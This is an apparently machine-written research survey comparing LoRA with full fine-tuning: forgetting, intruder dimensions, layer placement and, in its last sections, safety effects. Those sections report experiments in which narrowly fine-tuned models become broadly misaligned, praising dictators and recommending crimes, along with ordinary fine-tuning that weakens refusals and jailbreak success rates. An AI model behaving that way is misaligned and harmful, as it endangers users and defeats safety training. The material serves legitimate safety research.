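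Two smaller experiments give some support to the claim of near equality. Developers at Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and training software, tried to reproduce Thinking Machines Lab's result with a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps, the average reward followed the same curve as with full fine-tuning. However, they report only the reward during training and list one learning rate for each method. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning with rank-8 LoRA. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 35.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.6% for full fine-tuning, but they ran each experiment only once.

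### Forgetting after one round of training

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting using the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where random guessing gives about 0.33. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning on code, this score was 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After 16 epochs on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

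The researchers note that a method that changes the model less will trivially forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. On code, rank-256 LoRA reached 0.498 on HumanEval after four epochs and kept a general score of 0.631. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach 0.497, and by then its general score was 0.446. LoRA clearly forgot less here, even though it had learned as much. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, did not reduce forgetting the way LoRA did.

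In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between GSM8K accuracy and general ability. After two epochs of instruction tuning, it scored 0.641 on GSM8K and 0.599 on the general tests. Rank-256 LoRA had the same general score after four epochs but scored 0.625 on GSM8K. The difference was greater in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens, the two methods had almost the same general scores (0.616 and 0.618), but full fine-tuning scored 0.293 on GSM8K and LoRA scored 0.202.

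The length of training also mattered. On Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset that combines conversations, mathematics, code and other tasks, full fine-tuning had a general score of 0.660 after two epochs, compared with 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. After six epochs, its score had fallen to 0.621, below that of every LoRA adapter. Part of LoRA's reputation for forgetting less may therefore come from experiments that ran full fine-tuning for too long.

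Later studies have not found a consistent advantage for LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, such as a word limit. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78. Full fine-tuning on a customer-support dataset lowered the score to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Across the four tasks in the study, LoRA lowered scores about as much as full fine-tuning did. Training on one task also lowered the scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44.

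Huang and colleagues measured learning and forgetting for a dozen methods on two models. Their general score is the average of a factual knowledge test, a reasoning test and IFEval. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the base model after supervised training on mathematics.

| Model and method | Change in mathematics | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 |
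| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, full fine-tuning | +6.1 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA, rank 8 | −3.7 | −16.5 |

On Qwen, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. On Llama it learned less and forgot more, and at every rank from 4 to 32 it finished below the base model in mathematics. Such a poor result suggests that the settings were at fault. Huang and colleagues used a batch size of 256, at which *Learning Rate Matters* reports that LoRA performs worse, and a learning rate only four times that of full fine-tuning. Their results show that LoRA can forget a great deal with plausible settings, but they are weak evidence of how it behaves when well tuned. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them, had the best overall trade-off, though some of the researchers had helped to develop it.

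Changes in the model's general score depended more on whether training was supervised or used reinforcement learning than on the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics by reinforcement learning, its general score rose by 1.7 points with full fine-tuning and 1.3 with LoRA. They suggest that reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its original behaviour because it trains on text it generated. In medicine, the general score fell by about 4 points with each method, compared with 11 to 13 in supervised training.

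Huang and colleagues also found that many supervised runs had moved the weights further than necessary. When they multiplied a finished update by a number between 0 and 1, the model often recovered general ability and kept much of what it had learned. Stopping training earlier did not give the same result. Some of the forgetting in these comparisons therefore depends on the size of the final update, which a user can reduce after training.

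All these results concern LoRA and its relatives. Huang and colleagues, Biderman and colleagues, and Thinking Machines Lab did not test adapter layers like those Houlsby and colleagues designed, so their findings on learning rates and forgetting may not apply to such layers.

### Choosing a method

Full fine-tuning is the better choice for continued pretraining on billions of tokens, where LoRA fell behind even at rank 256. It is also safer when training requires very large batches, or when small differences in loss matter and there is enough memory.

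For instruction tuning on datasets of ordinary size, LoRA can do about as well as full fine-tuning if it is applied to the feed-forward matrices and its learning rate is tuned separately, starting at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Rank 64 was enough for 5,000 examples, but difficult material such as code may need rank 256. Much lower ranks seem to be enough for reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. LoRA reliably reduces memory use, but not always training time. Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations often trained more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size, although LoRA needs fewer calculations.

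LoRA greatly reduced forgetting in Biderman and colleagues' instruction tuning on code, but reduced it little or not at all in several other cases, so wanting to avoid forgetting is not a sufficient reason to choose it. Anyone who needs the model's old abilities has to test for them with the adapter switched on.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how varied their answers are. Biderman and colleagues had each model write 50 programs for every HumanEval problem. Full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct programs than LoRA, and LoRA fewer than the base model. Huang and colleagues saw a related change when they extended reinforcement learning on mathematics from 200 to 500 steps. With full fine-tuning, the average accuracy of a single answer rose from 47.6% to 48.9%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 78.6% to 73.6%. With LoRA, that share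 fell from 76.7% to 73.8%. The models had become slightly more reliable on the problems they could solve, but they no longer solved some others within 64 attempts.

Two models with the same scores may also differ in how their weights changed. LoRA can add strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to a weight matrix. These directions resemble none of the base model's singular vectors, and testing the model on the fine-tuning task may not reveal them.

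## What the trained weights look like inside

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then compared the weights. Rank-8 LoRA scored within 1.1 points of full fine-tuning on five tasks and 2.4 points behind on the sixth. Despite the similar scores, LoRA had added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning had mostly adjusted existing directions.

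### Finding intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues class a singular vector of a fine-tuned matrix as an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a threshold ε. Their algorithm counts intruders as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a base matrix and of its fine-tuned version.
2. Take the k left singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that have the largest singular values (usually k = 10).
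3. Compare each of them with all the left singular vectors of the base matrix, and note the highest cosine similarity.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if that highest value is below ε.
5. Repeat this for every weight matrix in the model and add up the counts.

A vector can differ from all the base matrix's singular vectors, even though together they span the whole space, because it can combine a little of each. In two dimensions, every vector has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of two perpendicular directions, ignoring sign. In n dimensions, the highest cosine can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a matrix with 4,096 rows.

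As an example, take a 100 × 100 diagonal base matrix with singular values 10, 9.9, 9.8 and so on down to 0.1. Its singular vectors are the coordinate directions. Let u be the unit vector whose entries are all 0.1, so that its cosine with each singular vector is 0.1. Adding the rank-1 update 20uuᵀ gives a matrix whose largest singular value is about 25.4, compared with 10 in the base matrix. The matching singular vector has a cosine of at most 0.13 with any base singular vector, so it is an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. With the weaker update 2uuᵀ, the top singular vector keeps a cosine of about 0.76 with the base matrix's top singular vector, so it is not an intruder.

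Shuttleworth and colleagues also examined the LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. LoRA produced intruders at every rank up to 256 in these models, and at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA adapter of rank 2,048, trained on mathematics, also had none, and its pattern closely resembled that of full fine-tuning. The contrast between the two methods is clearest for the strongest directions, and they looked very similar in the LLaMA2-7B models trained on code instructions when the researchers counted intruders over larger shares of the singular vectors.

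An intruder's singular value grows gradually during training, so the intruder rises in the ranking, and its direction keeps changing. The number of intruders was about the same across random seeds, and four variants of LoRA also produced them.

Intruder dimensions seem to arise partly because the update is a product, BA, and multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the difference between their strong and weak directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of strong intruder dimensions dropped sharply. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions, as did fixing the scaling constant α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank. With α fixed at 8, even adapters of very high rank had them.

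### Intruders and forgetting

To measure forgetting in RoBERTa, the researchers computed its loss on a sample of its pretraining data. They trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates and recorded the loss and the number of intruders after each epoch. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97, where 1 means they always rise together. For the LLaMA2-7B models it was 0.59. Neither comparison showed a significant relationship between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task. At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

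These correlations do not show that intruders cause forgetting. A higher learning rate or a longer run moves the weights further, which could separately produce more intruders and more forgetting. The 0.97 figure also comes from one task and one rank, and it includes repeated measurements of the same training runs.

Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly, after training had finished. In each matrix they took the intruder with the largest singular value σ and replaced the matrix with

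W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where W₀ is the base matrix, ΔW is the weight difference, and u and v are the intruder's left and right singular vectors. The fine-tuned matrix already contains σuvᵀ, so this leaves λσuvᵀ. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. The results below are for λ = 0.3. Forgetting here means the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused, and all changes are relative to the unaltered fine-tuned model.

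| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa, question pairs | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

The first row is one of the most favourable cases. In some others, the model lost much of what it had learned. Milder shrinking was safer. At λ = 0.7, accuracy fell by at most 2.7% in the twelve cases tested, and forgetting fell by 4% to 33%.

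This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, because the model before and after the change differs only in the strength of one component per matrix. The training history is the same, so a difference in learning rate or training length cannot explain the result. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting, as one would expect if they cause it. In RoBERTa, the researchers also shrank a neighbouring pretrained singular vector with a similar singular value. Forgetting then rose and accuracy fell more sharply, so weakening just any strong direction does not help.

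The neighbour test shows that intruders cause forgetting, but not that they cause more of it than the rest of the update does. Most of an intruder's strength comes from the fine-tuning update, so shrinking the intruder moves the matrix part of the way back to the base weights, whereas shrinking a pretrained direction moves it further away. Huang and colleagues recovered general ability by shrinking the whole update, without singling out any directions. A stricter control would shrink an equally large part of the update that is not an intruder.

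Intruders also account for only part of the forgetting. Roughly half to seven eighths of it remained in the cases above, though the researchers changed only one intruder per matrix. In their comparisons after a single task, full fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting than LoRA but produced almost no intruders, so other kinds of weight change must cause forgetting too.

When two models score equally well on the new task, Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the one with fewer intruders. This requires only the two sets of weights, not test data, which is also why researchers have tried similar measurements for auditing adapters. Shuttleworth and colleagues' results support the advice for LoRA models trained from the same base, but using it to choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning would often favour the model that had forgotten more.

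### Training on one task after another

If intruders cause forgetting, forgetting should get worse as they accumulate over repeated fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, starting with MNLI. After each task, they merged the LoRA adapter into the weights and started a new one. Before testing the model on any task, they retrained a classification head for it, so the test measured whether the features for that task had survived.

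LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training moved on to later tasks, performance on earlier ones fell faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full fine-tuning. It fell fastest at the lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions (high-ranking singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained weights). Each task added more of these dimensions.

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, found the reverse. He trained BERT-base on four tasks in the order RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2 (which asks whether a film review is positive). Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA, over five random seeds. With RoBERTa-base, it fell by 24.2 points with full fine-tuning and 1.7 with LoRA.

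The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, rank-8 LoRA | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |
| Matrices with an adapter | All except the embeddings | Queries and values |
| Merging after each task | Yes | None described |
| Head retrained before each test | Yes | None described |

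The learning rate is the most likely explanation. Shuttleworth and colleagues used a rate 15 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which is close to the usual advice, while Pandey used the same rate for both. LoRA also seems to have learned very little in his experiment, which would leave it little to forget. Its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives an average accuracy just after training on each task of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always gave the most common answer would also average about 60% on these four validation sets.

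When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting rose to 5.6%, but averaging across tasks hid a drop of 35.8 to 37.5 points in MRPC accuracy. About 68% of the MRPC validation pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would show roughly the same drop.

The amount of training also differed greatly. Shuttleworth and colleagues may have trained for more than 100,000 steps on the 363,000 question pairs, the second task in their sequence. Pandey trained for about 700 steps on MRPC and 375 on SST-2, which he capped at 2,000 examples. In a separate test of rank-8 adapters, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that more training data produced more intruders.

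Merging may also contribute, because it leaves the old intruder dimensions in the weights and gives each new task a fresh adapter. Six rank-8 adapters can therefore change up to 48 directions per matrix, while one adapter trained throughout can change only eight. But merging cannot be the whole explanation. When Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated their sequence with α fixed at 8, high-rank adapters forgot much more, even though merging and task order were unchanged.

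Task order seems to matter less. Pandey reports that LoRA also forgot less in other orders, but he tested this only with his own training recipe. An experiment that varied the learning rate and merging separately would settle the question, but nobody has run one yet. Storing a separate adapter for each task avoids forgetting.

### Forgetting in the output head

Pandey also tested how forgetting changes as more of BERT-base is frozen. Forgetting was 14.8% when the last two layers could change, 13.2% when only the last layer could, and 5.2% when the attention part of that layer was frozen too. With all twelve layers frozen, it was 3.1%. He concludes that forgetting drops once about 95% of the parameters are frozen. But the steps also froze different kinds of parameters, and the more restricted models may have learned less because every model used the same learning rate.

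Because all twelve layers are frozen in the last result, they compute the same features before and after training on a new task. The remaining forgetting must come from the small trained part after them, which the tasks evidently shared.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) shows how much damage the output end can do in models that generate text. The output head is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The model takes the dot product of its final vector with each row, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. LoRA normally leaves this matrix frozen.

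The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text with a rank-16 adapter. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code, and learning as the fall in loss on Korean. Forgetting was 0.121 nats per token with the head frozen and 2.820 nats, 23 times as much, when the head was trained too. An increase of 2.820 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about 6% of its former value. The model with the trained head had lost most of its ability to predict English and code, and it had also learned slightly less Korean.

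| Training method | Forgetting (nats) | Learning (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA, head frozen | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA, head trained | 2.820 | 0.194 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA, head frozen | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA, head trained | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, no adapter, only the head frozen | 5.129 | −0.137 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has tied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them. Training the head separately breaks that tie, so the experiment changed both the head's training and the model's structure. Han and colleagues therefore repeated it with TinyLlama-1.1B, which has separate matrices, and forgetting still rose 16-fold.

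All the runs in the table used a learning rate ten times higher than the best rate for full fine-tuning, because the adapter learned the most Korean at that rate. Full fine-tuning of Qwen at its best rate caused 0.629 nats of forgetting, so the 2.820 nats do not support a general comparison between LoRA with a trained head and full fine-tuning.

The last row of the table shows that freezing the head is not enough to prevent forgetting at this high rate. Without an adapter's rank limit, the rest of the network changed so much that forgetting exceeded 5 nats and the model became worse at Korean too. LoRA's protection here depended on both the frozen head and the limited rank. The adapter experiments cover only one rank and two small models.

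Han and colleagues attribute the damage to how the optimiser treats tokens that never appear in the new data. Let h be the model's final vector at some position and p_t the probability it gives to token t. If t is not the correct next token, the gradient for its row in the head is p_t·h, and training lowers the token's score. If t is correct, the gradient is (p_t − 1)h, which raises it. Many English tokens never occur in a Korean corpus, so training lowers their scores at every position.

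Each of these gradients is tiny, but the Adam optimiser enlarges the resulting steps. It divides the average gradient by the sum of the square root of the average squared gradient and a small constant ε (unrelated to the intruder threshold ε). If a gradient stays near 0.00000005, the average gradient and the square root are about equal. With the default ε of 0.00000001, the weight then moves by about 83% of the full learning rate at every step, even though it has almost no effect on the loss for Korean.

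Raising the constant to 0.0001 for the head alone cuts that step to 0.05% of the learning rate. When Han and colleagues did this while training the adapter and the head together, forgetting fell from 2.820 to 0.252 nats in Qwen and from 1.018 to 0.077 in TinyLlama. Both models also learned more Korean than with the head frozen. These results support their explanation, because the change mainly slows the weights that receive very small gradients.

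The head's share of forgetting is smaller in full fine-tuning. In five models, freezing the parts of the output matrix with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the parts of the body with much larger gradients removed 26 to 57% of the forgetting, but also 1 to 41% of the learning. So forgetting also arises inside the network, where it is harder to separate from learning.

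How much a frozen head reduces forgetting also depends on the data, and it helps most when the new text uses a very different vocabulary. When the researchers fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the head removed less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward networks removed 28 to 40%. The models had seen plenty of English in pretraining, so the new data left fewer familiar tokens unused.

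### Choosing which layers to adapt

If some layers contribute more to forgetting than others, leaving those layers without an adapter might reduce forgetting. In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose layers by measuring how much each one changes the direction of its input. They run 100 examples through the base model, compute the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output vectors, and add LoRA adapters only where the similarity is below 0.85.

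The researchers trained four models of one to eight billion parameters on mathematics and on code, and tested forgetting with three sets of common-sense and science questions. The figures are percentage-point gains over LoRA applied to all layers.

| Training data | Gain on the new task | Gain on the general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.4 to 1.1 | 6.0 to 14.3 |
| Code | 0.1 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 6.2 |

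The gains are small on the new tasks but look substantial on the general tests. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on mathematics, the general score was 25.8% with adapters on all layers, 27.1% with adapters on randomly chosen layers, and 31.8% with adapters on the same number of selected layers. Most of that improvement came from the choice of layers, since using fewer layers at random added only 1.3 points.

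However, some of these scores may reflect how a model formats its answers more than what it knows. Before LoRA training, Llama-3-8B scored 32.0% on the general tests, far below the smaller Llama-3.2-3B at 59.1%. After LoRA training on code, the 8B model scored 61.7%, although training on code is unlikely to teach common sense. After training on mathematics, it scored 18.5% on a test with three answer choices per question, well below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that picks an answer each time would not normally do so badly, so many of its replies were probably in a form the test did not recognise. Selecting layers may have preserved the expected format as well as, or instead of, the underlying ability.

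Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommend nearly the opposite choice of layers. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the final layers had changed most, while the middle layers, from about 20% to 80% of the depth, had stayed stable. In the largest model, a measure of activation similarity stayed above 0.98 through most of the network and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. LoRA adapters trained in only the middle layers reached 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. Training only the first or last fifth of the layers gave worse results.

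By contrast, the layers that Pang and colleagues consider most worth adapting are mostly near the beginning and at the end of the network. Both groups report better results on the new task when they adapt only some layers than when they adapt all of them. An all-layer adapter can reproduce any partial one by leaving the other updates at zero, so its lower score must come from how it was trained rather than from a limit on what it can represent. Different training settings might shrink or reverse the 9.5-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found.

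Zhao and colleagues also suggest that forgetting happens mainly in the top layers because those change most. This is an interpretation, since the new task may need those large changes. Houlsby and colleagues found that removing trained adapters from later layers hurt performance on the new task more than removing them from earlier layers, which fits that possibility. Han and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier attempts to locate forgetting by how far weights had moved, and froze parts of the network during training to avoid the problem.

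Adapting fewer layers has a more predictable effect on training time and memory use. In *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put adapters in only 5 of 35 layers of Qwen3-8B. Training was 55 to 75% faster, and performance on the new tasks fell by 9 to 17%. They found no rule for choosing layers that worked best in every case, and recommend measuring each layer's likely benefits and drawbacks for the specific model. Pang and colleagues, who kept more layers, had smaller savings, with training on mathematics taking 10 to 30% less time and 4 to 14% less memory.

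## Experiments on how adapters change a model's safety behaviour

Training only a few parameters can change a model's behaviour substantially. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a rank-1 LoRA adapter can make a 14-billion-parameter model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to the adapter's training data. On a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, such an adapter has 10,240 parameters, less than a millionth of the model. Other researchers have used rank-1 adapters to make models refuse harmful requests.

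### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered in 2025 that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave broadly, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) summarises their main results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. A second model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the rate depends heavily on the questions.

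As a control, Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. Training on this version mostly did not cause broad misalignment, which seems to depend more on the apparent intention behind the answers than on their content.

Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect by training LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Using their recipe, Nadaf trained adapters with three random seeds and found that 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned. In another of his experiments, a model trained on bad advice on four subjects gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model trained on an equally large and varied harmless dataset. None of the base model's 400 answers were misaligned.

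In Nadaf's own runs on the code data, the security-course control did not lower misalignment. The rate was 1.8 to 5.2% after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the security-course version. Both rates are low, but the result shows that a control that works in one model may fail in another.

Emergent misalignment also occurs without adapters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter model produced it at a rate of 24%.

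### What a rank-1 adapter lets researchers see

At rank 1, the LoRA matrices A and B are a single row a and a single column b, so the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

The adapter responds to the input direction a and pushes the output along the direction b. For each token, a·x gives the strength and sign of the push. If a = (0.6, 0.8), a token with activation x = (5, 0) gives a·x = 3, so the adapter adds 3αb. A token with activation (−4, 3) gives a·x = 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

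*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes how to record this number for every adapted matrix while the model runs, so that researchers can check which tokens produce large values. Its adapter was trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning and covers seven matrices in each layer of a 32-billion-parameter model. The update determines the two vectors of a rank-1 adapter, except for their length and sign, but it doesn't determine the individual rows and columns of A and B at higher ranks.

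Knowing an adapter's output direction is not enough to determine its effect on the final answer, because all the later layers process the altered activations. A small parameter count also does not limit how much the adapter can change those activations. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) follows Turner and colleagues in setting α to 256 at rank 1, which multiplies the product BA by 256. Its rank-32 adapter uses a multiplier of only 2.

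### Why so small a change has such broad effects

Nadaf's explanation is that the base model can already represent a reckless speaker, and the adapter only has to activate that representation. To look for this representation, he ran the same answers through the unmodified model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the directions for different subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict.

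He then added these directions to the base model's activations, without changing any weights. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as he added them more strongly, while random directions of the same size had no effect. When he removed the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% when he removed nothing and 27.5% when he removed random directions. Removing them only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model can produce the same behaviour in other ways, or this weaker intervention is not enough to prevent it.

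The experiments are good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but they do not show that the directions are specific to misalignment. Removing the directions during training also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so the directions may carry the ability to play any reckless character. All the measurements come from one model.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the outcome depends partly on the starting model. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions would later receive more misaligned answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers for twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment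 spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task, so a safety test that varies only the subject could miss much of the variation.

### Reversals and answer length

Rao and colleagues alternated between training a model on risky and on safe financial advice, with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. Misalignment appeared, then vanished after about 40 safe examples, and did not return when they trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

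Rao and colleagues also tried to reproduce a sudden change in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. A change appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. They confirm the basic effect but cast doubt on using such a change as a warning sign.

Askin and colleagues found that training on safe data for almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero. This is consistent with Rao and colleagues' conclusion that misalignment can be reversed, but it does not show that the model would resist further bad training.

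### Weakened refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. The models Rao and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests, stayed largely the same.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless and the user means well. According to the summary of that work in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), full fine-tuning on harmless data lowered safety, and some parameter-efficient methods seemed even more disruptive.

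Taraghi and colleagues looked for the same effect in 235 models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. They used four base models and four methods: LoRA, (IA)³, prompt tuning and its variant P-Tuning. They measured safety as the percentage of 330 harmful requests that received a safe response. This score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but results differed widely. Of the base models, only Gemma declined significantly, while Mistral's results varied most.

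The number of trained parameters did not predict the loss of safety. Prompt tuning and (IA)³ both train very few parameters, yet prompt tuning lowered safety more often than LoRA did, while (IA)³ had the most stable scores. Taraghi and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would have lowered safety more.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at nearly equal task performance. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to summarise conversations and scored the summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. The last column below gives the percentage of answers to 330 harmful requests that a judge model put in the most harmful of five categories.

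| Model | Summary score | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1 | 1.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.4 | 5.5% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 50.3 | 2.4% |

These percentages correspond to 4, 18 and 8 answers. LoRA did less damage here, but a difference of ten answers in a single training run is weak evidence. Luo and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times higher. The LoRA model may have stayed safer because training changed it less. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* showed that the choice of learning rate can change the result of such a comparison.

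### Why the studies disagree

In other measurements, the effect of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data ranges from seriously damaging a model's safety to improving it. In *HyperSafe* (2026), the average rate of harmful answers rose from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

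Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how such conflicts can arise. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings, and tested them after each of five epochs on up to 1,840 harmful requests. Safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and then improved. By the end of training, the two eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before it, and only the smallest, one-billion-parameter model was less safe on average.

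Researchers who stop training after one epoch, as Luo and colleagues did, may therefore find more harm than those who train until task accuracy peaks. However, Taraghi and colleagues found little difference between one and five epochs.

Some of the apparent harm came from errors by Llama Guard, which judged the replies. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes replied to a harmful request with a single letter or word, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe though they contained no harmful information. Taraghi and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding 29 of their 264 models, which had either failed to run properly or lost much of their conversational ability.

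Refusal and harmlessness are different measures. A model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining the dangers of what the user asks for, and a higher refusal rate can mean that the model has become less willing to help with anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the results from a judge of harmfulness and a judge of compliance did not match. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning requires matched task scores, suitable learning rates, several training runs and a check that the answers still make sense.

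### Safety training through an adapter

Adapters can also strengthen refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 4,000 examples that paired harmful requests with safe responses. They ran full fine-tuning on these examples alone and on a mixture of them with 12,000 general examples. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and with tests of knowledge and mathematics.

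| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixture | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
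| Full fine-tuning, mixture | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

On Llama, LoRA stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning on safety data alone and kept almost all of the model's measured ability. Mistral-7B lost more ability with LoRA, its knowledge score falling from 56.8 to 53.4, although its jailbreak success rate fell from 56.7% to 7.2%.

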